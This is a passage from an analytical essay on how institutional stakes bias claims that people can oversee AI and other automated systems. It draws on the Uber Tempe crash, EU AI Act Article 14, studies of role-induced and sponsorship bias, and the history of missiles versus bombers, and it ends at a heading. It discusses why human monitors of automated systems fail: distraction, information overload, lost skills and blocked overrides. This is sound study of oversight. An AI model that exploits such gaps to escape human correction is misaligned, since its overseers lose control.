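# Institutional self-interest as a source of bias in judging whether human oversight is feasible

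## What does it mean to say that people can, or cannot, keep an AI system under control?

Institutional self-interest can bias an organisation's judgement of whether people can keep an automated system under control, because the organisation often gains from one of the answers. A company selling a self-driving car has reasons to say that a driver can supervise it, while a union whose members do the supervising has reasons to say that nobody can manage without them. These reasons don't make either statement false, but they are grounds for asking how the speaker reached it. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. It arose with autopilots and guided missiles, and has arisen again now that companies sell AI agents, which are programs that pursue a user's goal across websites, files and other software.

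Human oversight means people watching an automated system with the power to correct or stop it. A feasibility claim is a statement that people can, or cannot, do this in practice. "A doctor will catch this program's mistakes" is a feasibility claim, and so is "no human could react fast enough to supervise this".

### Where the person stands

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers usually describe a person's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time to change the result. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate, which blocks the process until someone opens it, and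 the person on the loop to a switch, which someone must throw to stop a process that is already running.

Their example is a car whose driver can hold all three positions. Suppose the car asks the driver to confirm every lane change. The driver is then in the loop, and the car stays in its lane unless the driver responds. The same car picks its own route around a traffic jam, though the driver may overrule it. Here the driver is on the loop, and the car takes the new route unless the driver intervenes. When an obstacle appears ahead, the car brakes faster than any person could, so the driver is out of the loop for that action. Baum and Laux add that a person might still have set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. That influences how the car behaves, though it comes too early to affect any particular stop. Whether a person is in control of the car therefore depends on which action is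 meant.

Military usage is similar but not identical. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the Pentagon's definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor and halt an engagement. With humans out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once it is activated. The first category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which rely on autonomous functions to reach a target that a person has picked, so an official can correctly say that a weapon has a human in the loop even when the human's part ended at launch.

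A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, like a clerk who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without looking. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than such a clerk.

### What a feasibility claim asserts

Anyone who says that people can oversee a system is really asserting several things at once. The overseer has enough time to act before the harm happens, enough information to see it coming, the competence to know what to do, the attention to notice, and the authority to stop the system. Researchers cut this list in different ways. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derive four conditions from it:

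- causal power, meaning that some action open to the person would avert the danger;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows of the danger and of that action;
- self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the danger.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, watched scientists test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory and list knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The overlap is large. The item most easily forgotten is the overseer's own motive, and it ties in closely with authority: *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a principle of design that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)

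 lists under "authority": overriding the system must carry no career cost for the person who does it.

Anyone who claims that people can keep an AI system under control must defend every one of these conditions, because all of them have to hold together. To argue that people cannot, it is enough to show that one condition fails and that no redesign would repair it.

Each condition can fail separately. Time is the simplest case. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. The information condition can fail when there is too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a trial in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating AI agents, a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user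 would have had to read 7,230 words to check their steps. Overseers can also lose competence, because they keep their skills through practice and the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. This is a central concern of the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026).

People may have formal authority to override an AI system but be unable to use it in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes a case from Polish job centres, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

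A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the claim that people can control an AI system can be true under one condition and false under another. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the operator had a clear line of sight throughout. Uber's training course for operators included motorised dummies as pedestrians. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before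 it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also described this kind of prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely needs help. The claim that a trained operator can stop this car in time was therefore right about the time available but wrong about whether the operator would be paying attention.

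In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It told investigators that the change let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's task simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The NTSB found that the cut had removed a layer of safety. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put the second person back. These events alone don't show whether wanting to run more cars biased Uber's judgement that one person was enough.

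### Possible, desirable, affordable

People often use the same words to make three different claims. "People can oversee this system" is a factual claim that a trial can test. "People should oversee this system" is a value judgement. Someone may hold it even where oversight does not improve results, because they believe a human being ought to answer for a death or a prison sentence. "We can afford to have people oversee this system" is a claim about money and speed of work, and its truth depends on who is paying.

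The Uber case shows the difference between the first and the third. Uber could put two people in each car, since it had done so before and later did so again, but having fewer people per car let it run more cars with the same staff. Manheim and Homewood observe that limits set in advance may be the only workable form of control, either because a system is too fast or because human involvement costs too much. Speed may make oversight impossible, but an organisation can still choose to pay for oversight that is expensive. If it calls such oversight impossible, it avoids an argument about who should pay. Passi and Singh similarly note that AI agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. This gives customers a good reason to dislike close supervision but doesn't show that it would fail.

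People can also assume that humans are able to control an AI system because they believe humans should. For example, lawmakers who want a human to have the final say may write a rule that works only if people are able to exercise that authority.

### A law that presumes oversight, and an argument against it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. As published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it safely, for instance with a stop button. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the safeguards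 that a provider builds into the product, and the general duty has no exception for a system that nobody could oversee.

Manheim and Homewood object that the premise that oversight is effective is offered without evidence. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, had already found that the Commission's draft required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The premise has not yet been tested in practice either, because an amending regulation postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from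 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight as a general prescription because people are bad at it. The argument concerns AI systems that advise a human decision-maker. According to Himmelreich, people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they set the advice aside when following it would help most. Himmelreich proposes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, and that others may make the commitment for them if they do not.

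This argument is serious but limited. It depends on the machine's advice being better than the person's judgement in the hard cases, and it bears less directly on someone whose task is to stop a malfunctioning machine. Himmelreich's decision-makers defer too little to the machine, but there is also evidence of people deferring too much. The European Union's paper cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Sterz and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found mixed results, including cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. An informed person with nothing to gain could still judge human oversight to be feasible or not.

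### Who gains from which answer

When a question is open, interests can influence the answer, sometimes without the speaker noticing. A stake is what an organisation gains or loses depending on the answer, and there are three main kinds in this field. A role stake concerns the work that gives a profession or an institution its purpose and standing, a product stake concerns sales, and a headcount stake concerns the number of people on the payroll, which the organisation may want to protect or cut.

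| Who is speaking | Main stake | Answer that tends to suit them | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a threatened role | Role | People can do this, and must | The answer keeps their work necessary |
| Sellers of supervised products | Product | The user can stay in control | A human backstop reassures buyers and may absorb the blame |
| Sellers of autonomy | Product | People cannot keep up, or need not | A system that works alone is then worth more |
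| Employers who want fewer staff | Headcount | One person can watch many machines, or nobody need watch | Each overseer costs a wage |
| Unions | Headcount | Oversight works, with enough people | The answer protects members' jobs |
| Regulators | Role | People can oversee it if firms follow the rules | Rules that rest on oversight keep their point |
| Safety researchers | Role | Not yet, and not without more research | Funding and standing depend on a problem that is serious and soluble |

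The expectations in the table are inferred from incentives and need to be tested against the cases. Some rows are better supported than others. For regulators, Laux notes that public trust is an aim in its own right, because people are more likely to use a technology they trust. Laux also cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. A regulator with that aim benefits when people believe that oversight works, whether or not it does.

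A single organisation can also occupy two rows. Passi and Singh recount that when OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the product could handle complex tasks from start to finish and told users "you're always in control". OpenAI was promoting both the product's autonomy and the user's supervision of it. Employers and unions may agree that people can oversee a machine but disagree about how many people that takes, so a bare "yes" or "no" can hide the part of the answer that affects their interests.

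## How can a stake bend a technical judgement that is honestly made?

An organisation's stake in a system can bias even an honest judgement about whether people can control it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want. In *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, a review of research on how partisan roles affect lawyers, Frenkel and Stark (2016) note that the pull of a favoured belief is likely to grow as the data become more complex and ambiguous. Claims about whether oversight is feasible often rest on such data. For example, engineers may have to judge from a handful of trials whether an operator will notice a rare fault in the eighth hour of a shift, and competent engineers can interpret those trials differently.

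### Taking a side changes how people read the evidence

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the ruling of a judge who had read the same file applied.

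Before bargaining, each student guessed what the judge had awarded. A close guess earned money or marks, so nobody gained by guessing high or low. Even so, among the 26 pairs who bargained under these plain conditions, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by an average of $21,783, compared with the judge's award of $30,560. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle, although delay cost both sides money.

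In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues varied only when students learned their side in a dispute, to address the possibility that stubborn people both guess optimistically and refuse to settle. According to the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some students learned their side before reading the file. Others read the file and guessed the award first, then learned their side just before bargaining. Students who knew their side while reading settled less often. The bias therefore seems to enter during the reading, and an estimate formed before a person has a side is harder to bend afterwards.

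Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when people knew their role early, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because they could trace how knowing the role reduced settlements. Participants gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, and this difference accounted for the whole fall in settlements. The effect in other settings is probably smaller than the original experiment found.

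*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a similar result from a bigger experiment. In it, 391 law students took randomly assigned roles in short mock hearings of a real insider-trading case, then predicted how the Supreme Court would rule. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less in the role. Comparing randomly assigned groups also lets researchers detect bias when nobody knows the right answer. The court's true chance of ruling for the government was a single number, so if the groups' estimates of it differ systematically, at least one group must be wrong.

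Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people leave the role and no longer have a reason to favor the conclusion. If that is right, an engineer who moves from a company to a regulator may still interpret the evidence as the company does.

### Experts and paid advisers

Students are a weak guide to how professionals behave, but a stake can bias professionals too. Forensic psychologists make a technical judgement when they use agreed scales to score how dangerous a criminal defendant is. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, experts who believe the prosecution hired them give higher risk scores on the same facts than experts who believe the defence did.

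Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 working auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company, but that difference could have been chance.

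An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had reason to be on their guard. The consent form told them that the study concerned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. They also did not have to face a client or defend their opinion, and no real fee depended on it.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their own slanted figures, which the experiment with auditors could not show. They recruited 112 members of the public, most of them young, to bargain over the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their side openly, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of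 accounting and finance, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. The gap between the two groups' estimates was nearly $8 million.

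How the agents were paid made no detectable difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some a payment tied to the sale price, and some the prospect of further business from their client. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a fixed fee for everyone, the sellers' agents still gave estimates about $5 million higher, so working for a client was enough to create the bias. An engineer on a flat salary, with no shares in the company, may therefore also lean towards the employer's answer. Money may still matter, because a few dollars in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a career. A field experiment on paid auditors in Gujarat, India, gives more direct evidence of what happens when somebody else pays.

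A conflict of interest exists when the person who must judge gains from one of the verdicts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realise how far such a conflict has compromised them, and they call this process "moral seduction". A conflict doesn't guarantee bias. For example, insurance professionals who imagined advising one side or the other in a traffic-accident claim have proposed much the same settlement whichever side they were on. They had only a couple of paragraphs of facts, which left less room for selective reading, and long habit may have kept them thinking like defendants.

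Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. Spamann reminded half the students in two of the classes to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", and their predictions stayed as lopsided as before. Babcock and colleagues had earlier explained the bias to bargainers, who then expected it in their opponents but considered themselves immune. Frenkel and Stark call this a "bias blind spot".

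One exercise did work in the mock lawsuit. Babcock and colleagues asked students in another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle. The students may have taken the request as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, which Babcock and colleagues acknowledge as a risk in any such study. Still, having to list five ways the operator could miss a fault makes engineers consider evidence they might otherwise overlook, which a manager's instruction to "be objective" does not.

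### Declaring the interest can make the advice worse

Most institutions rely on disclosure instead. The adviser declares the interest, and the listener allows for it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found disclosure in virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the adviser keep the interest.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure as a remedy, using jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses knew about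 that incentive.

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their interest. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the listener to discount a figure have a strategic reason to raise it. Disclosure also seems to ease their conscience, since the listener has had fair warning. The same three researchers examined both mechanisms in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

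How listeners respond to a disclosed interest matters just as much for feasibility claims. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which shares the earlier paper's title, explains why people discount biased advice too little. To correct a biased figure properly, a listener would need to know how strongly the interest affects that particular adviser, which a disclosure statement doesn't include. Many patients accept that gifts and payments sway doctors in general but can't imagine that they sway their own doctor. People also tend to be influenced by a number they have heard, even when they know it is worthless. Disclosure may sometimes even raise trust, because it makes the adviser look candid or deeply involved in the subject.

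Researchers dispute how far these results extend beyond the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some of them. They reply that disclosure does best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

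The advisers with the coin jars could exaggerate deliberately, so their behaviour is weak evidence about honest error. It is still relevant to how much declaring an interest helps the person who hears it. If a company notes at the start of its safety assessment that it sells the product, readers learn that it has a stake but not how many of the favourable findings to disbelieve.

### Decisions that tilt a result while every statement stays true

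An organisation can also reach a convenient answer even when every employee reasons well and every sentence in the final document is correct, because someone has to choose which questions to ask, and that choice can favour the organisation.

Suppose a company wants to know whether one person can supervise twenty warehouse robots. The answer depends on what the supervisor is required to do. Most trained people can respond to an alarm within ten seconds, but the same people will fail if they have to stop a robot before it hits someone and the robot can reach a person in four seconds. Both requirements sound reasonable in a specification, so the department that writes it settles much of the answer by choosing one.

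Choosing a standard of comparison gives the same freedom. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards each named the districts they considered comparable to their own. The study found a self-serving bias in these judgements of fairness. Autor raises the doubt that negotiators may knowingly choose their examples for tactical reasons. Honest and tactical choices look the same to an outsider. A company may compare its supervisor with an exhausted night-shift worker, while a union compares the same supervisor with a rested crew of three, and both may sincerely think they have picked the natural benchmark.

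A stake can also influence the choice of test. A twenty-minute trial with faults that the supervisor expects measures reaction time, whereas an eight-hour shift with a single unannounced fault measures attention. Uber's training with dummy pedestrians gave its operators practice in reacting, but the deciding factor in the Tempe crash was attention. Good training results could be honestly reported and still be weak evidence that operators would stay attentive.

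Then someone has to classify the results. Suppose the supervisor misses a fault because they glanced at a phone. The company can record this as the supervisor's misconduct, without faulting the design, or as a failure of supervision, since people who watch reliable machines do look away. A critic, in turn, may count every missed alarm as a failure, even when a second safeguard stopped the robot.

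When evidence is thin, the judgement can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the supervisor catches all the faults in 30 staged trials. If the true miss rate were as high as 9.5%, 30 straight catches would still happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the trials can't rule that rate out. The company can truthfully say it has no evidence of supervisors missing faults, while an opponent can truthfully say there is no proof that they catch even 95% of them. To show by the same standard that supervisors miss fewer than 1%, the company would need 299 trials without a miss. The side that bears the burden of proof will probably lose, and the organisation with the stake often sets the rule about which side bears it.

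Research described by Carnegie Mellon University found that doctors and financial planners are biased when they judge conflict-of-interest policies that would bind them. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, noted that the medical and financial industries have generally written their own policies.

Hiring and promotion can produce the same result over a longer period. Suppose a company's engineers honestly disagree about whether supervision works. If those who think it does are promoted faster and those who doubt it leave, the senior staff will become nearly unanimous, even though each formed that opinion independently, perhaps long before joining. Their agreement will feel like the considered view of everyone who knows the system, but it will reflect how the company selected them as much as the strength of the evidence.

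Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship affects published results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded from other sources. According to its summary, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report effectiveness results that favoured the sponsor's product. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

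The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. In six papers that examined this, results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Checklists for judging trial quality did not explain the pattern, and Lundh and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an industry bias that the standard checks miss. A Medical Xpress article on the review (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study: how it frames the question, designs and conducts the trial, analyses the data, selects results for publication and spins the conclusions. A sponsor can do most of these things without reporting false data.

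Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often even without bias. That explains the favourable results better than it explains conclusions that don't match the results. The review also concerns drugs and devices, for which trials have protocols and regulators read the data. Nobody has made a comparable count of studies that test whether people can control an automated system.

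### Who doubts a technology least

Some people in an organisation doubt its technology more than others do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described one pattern in these doubts in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. He drew on interviews with many of the engineers and officials involved to study how people came to believe the official accuracy figures when nobody could test a missile on its wartime route over the North Pole.

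MacKenzie summarised the pattern as a curve called the certainty trough, which plots people's uncertainty against their distance from the work that produces the knowledge. The engineers who build and test the system are closest to that work, and they have considerable doubts because they know which assumptions went into the figures. Uncertainty is lowest in the middle, among people who are committed to the technology and use the figures without producing them, such as programme managers and military planners. It is highest among those furthest away, who are outside the programme or back a rival technology.

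Senator Barry Goldwater, an Air Force Reserve general and the Republican candidate for president in 1964, publicly questioned whether America's long-range missiles were dependable. He and others who shared these doubts wanted the country to keep its piloted bombers, which were competing with missiles for money and a mission. They had an interest in finding faults in the missiles, but some of the faults they pointed to were real gaps in the testing.

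MacKenzie's curve is a sketch, with no measured units on either axis. If the pattern holds for human oversight, the most confident statements will come from people, such as hospital managers or ministers, who have adopted a system and rely on someone else's assurance that an operator can stop it. They may have a stake in the system, but they may also just be too far from the tests to have seen the awkward results, so their certainty is weak evidence that an operator can stop it.

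*Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modellers by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, challenged the left-hand end of MacKenzie's curve, where the people who build a model should be among the most sceptical of it because they know it from the inside. Lahsen spent years among the modellers, mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Many discussed the models' shortcomings freely, but some had put so much of their careers into a model that they became attached to it and at times spoke of its output as though it were the real atmosphere. They also had to defend the models to funders and the public. Researchers who worked with weather observations and had not built the models were sometimes better placed to see the faults.

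Lahsen also questioned whether makers and users are separate groups, because climate modellers do both jobs. So do engineers at an AI company who use their own systems every day. Makers' private doubts are therefore worth hearing, but their confidence is no more reliable than anyone else's. On Lahsen's evidence, a good person to ask is someone who understands the system well and whose career does not depend on it. Such people are scarce in a new field, where most of the experts work for the developers or for their critics.

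### What a listener may infer

An institution's stake in a judgement doesn't prove the judgement wrong. Treating the origin of a claim as proof that it is true or false is the genetic fallacy. A union that says nobody can supervise twenty robots is protecting its members' jobs, but it may still be right. Similarly, a vendor's profit doesn't show that its product is unsafe.

How much the source of a claim matters depends on what the speaker offers to support it. If the union publishes complete recordings of the trials, a listener can count the missed faults and mostly ignore who supplied the recordings, except when asking which trials are missing. A listener who is given only the union's professional opinion has to rely on its word, so the union's interest is relevant to how far to trust it.

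Probability theory gives a way to express this. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if it is true than if it is false. A speaker who says "controllable" only about controllable systems has a very high ratio. For a speaker who says it about everything the ratio is 1, and the statement carries no information, even on the occasions when it happens to be correct. To update a belief, the listener multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

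odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a listener starts out undecided, at 50%, about whether people can control a certain system. All the rates below are invented.

| Speaker | Says "controllable" when people can control the system | Says "controllable" when they can't | Belief after "controllable" | Belief after "not controllable" |
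|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | 90% | 20% | about 82% | about 11% |
| Vendor | 98% | 80% | about 55% | about 9% |

The neutral reviewer's "controllable" has a ratio of 90 to 20, or 4.5, which moves a listener from even odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The vendor's ratio is 98 to 80, or about 1.2, which moves the listener only to about 55%. The vendor's approval is still slight evidence that the system is controllable, so the listener has reason to discount it but no ground for believing the opposite, which is consistent with the point about the genetic fallacy.

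The last column shows the opposite effect. This vendor calls about 2% of controllable systems and 20% of uncontrollable ones "not controllable", so the statement is ten times as probable if it is true. Hearing it lowers belief that the system is controllable from 50% to about 9%, slightly further than the same statement from the neutral reviewer would.

Such an admission is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the person making it, so a listener learns more from it than from a convenient claim. American courts apply a similar idea to hearsay, which they normally exclude. They may admit an absent witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

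The example shows how the reasoning works, but its numbers shouldn't be used in a real dispute, because nobody knows the rates for a real vendor. Estimating them would require a long list of the vendor's past claims and a reliable verdict on each, and for most systems that verdict doesn't exist. The result is also sensitive to the guessed rates. If the vendor approved 50% of uncontrollable systems instead of 80%, its claim that a system is controllable would raise belief in that claim to about 66%. If it approved 95%, the claim would hardly change belief.

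Asking more vendors doesn't solve this problem. If five such vendors independently called the system controllable, belief that it is would rise to about 73%. But vendors in one industry tend to share a stake and may also use the same tests and consultants, so in the worst case five endorsements provide no more evidence than one.

Stakes can also pull in two directions, which makes it hard to tell which statements are against the speaker's interest. A vendor that also sells a fully autonomous product may gain by announcing that people can't keep up with the machine. Suppose it calls 10% of controllable systems uncontrollable, instead of 2%, while its rate for uncontrollable systems stays the same. Its "not controllable" would then lower a listener's belief that the system is controllable only to about 33%. The listener therefore has to find out what else the speaker sells before treating an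 admission as against the speaker's interest.

The person choosing the rates may also have a stake. A critic who assumes that vendors call every system controllable, whatever the facts, sets the ratio to 1, so no vendor's assurance can change the critic's mind. A customer who has already bought the system can reach the opposite result by assuming that vendors are seldom wrong. Frenkel and Stark cite studies in which people rated themselves less prone to bias than the average person, and there is no reason to think listeners are an exception.

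## Did an Air Force run by pilots misjudge missiles and drones?

Since 1945, the pilots who run the United States Air Force have repeatedly had to judge whether a machine could do a job without a crew aboard, and later events have tested some of their answers. Their careers gave them a stake in these judgments. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, officers rose to high rank by training as pilots and then commanding squadrons or wings. A weapon that flew itself threatened to make those skills less valuable.

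The claim that a machine needs people aboard differs slightly from the claim that people can oversee it, but both depend on what a person adds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that climbs above the atmosphere and falls on a target thousands of kilometres away. Once its engines stop, nobody can steer it or call it back. A military drone usually has a crew who stay in control, but they fly it from the ground instead of from a cockpit.

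### The case for the bomber

General Curtis LeMay led Strategic Air Command, which flew America's nuclear bombers, from 1948 to 1957, while it grew from 837 aircraft to 2,711. Lawrence Spinetta, a fighter pilot with experience of drone command, collected statements about missiles by LeMay and his deputy Thomas Power in *White vs. LeMay* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). In March 1953 Power wrote that progress in manned flight should be "at all times a priority objective", "regardless of the missile program". Because he gave manned flight priority however the missile program turned out, his statement is not evidence about the merits of missiles.

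LeMay predicted that Atlas, the first American ICBM, would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field". He also ranked ballistic missiles last among his command's funding priorities, a ranking that would have kept Atlas from getting that experience. In 1956 he told Congress that a well-trained and determined bomber force would get through any defence anyone could devise. Later he said that a force with manned weapons would "certainly have the advantage" over one without them.

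These statements appeal to the crew's quality without naming a decision that a crew could make but a guidance system couldn't. A more specific argument would have been that commanders can recall a bomber on its way to a target but not an ICBM. This is a sound point about human control, but it bears on whether a country should rely on missiles, not on whether missiles would work.

The bomber generals were sometimes right. In 1947 Power forecast that only subsonic bombers would carry out long-range bombing for the next ten years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) confirms that this was so. LeMay did not dismiss missiles outright, either. Neufeld's official Air Force history (1990) quotes him as calling an ICBM "the ultimate weapon in the strategic inventory", provided that it could launch instantly and was reliable, accurate and powerful enough.

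### How a specification put the missile out of reach

The first atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective to about half a mile. With the accuracy of the late 1940s, a missile flying 5,000 miles might have landed 75 miles from its target. In January 1951 the Air Force nevertheless asked the aircraft maker Convair to study a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a "circular error probable" of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the missiles should land within 1,500 feet of the target. Convair thought such a missile was possible, and that it might be 160 feet long and need five or six engines.

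A heavy bomb needed an enormous rocket, and a bomb that destroyed only a small area needed more precision than any guidance system could yet deliver. Anyone who accepted the specification therefore had good reason to think the ICBM was many years away. But the specification, like the supervisor's required reaction time in the warehouse example, was a choice, and it was made by an institution that preferred bombers. Donald MacKenzie, who described the certainty trough, thought the accuracy requirement was too strict and suggested that this preference may have shaped it.

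The hydrogen bomb changed the calculation. The United States tested an 82-ton device in November 1952, and physicists expected to shrink it quickly. In March 1953 Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, or one megaton. That was fifty times the power of the warhead first planned for Atlas.

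Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant to the Secretary of the Air Force, then set up a committee, code-named Tea Pot, of eleven scientists and engineers under von Neumann. In its report of 10 February 1954, the committee concluded that the warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds and that the permitted error could grow to "at least two, and probably three, nautical miles" (Gainor, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, 2011). The members thought the country could have a working ICBM in six to eight years if a new body took over managing the programme. Two days earlier, Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had published similar technical conclusions.

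A rough calculation suggests how much of the relaxed accuracy came from the bomb. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead fifty times as powerful can miss by about 3.7 times as much:

1,500 feet × ∛50 ≈ 5,500 feet ≈ 0.9 nautical miles

The committee allowed two to three times that distance. The difference is consistent with MacKenzie's suspicion that the old requirement was stricter than necessary. It could also mean that the committee had larger targets in mind, or counted fire damage, which grows faster with bomb size than blast damage does.

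### The reviewers had a stake too

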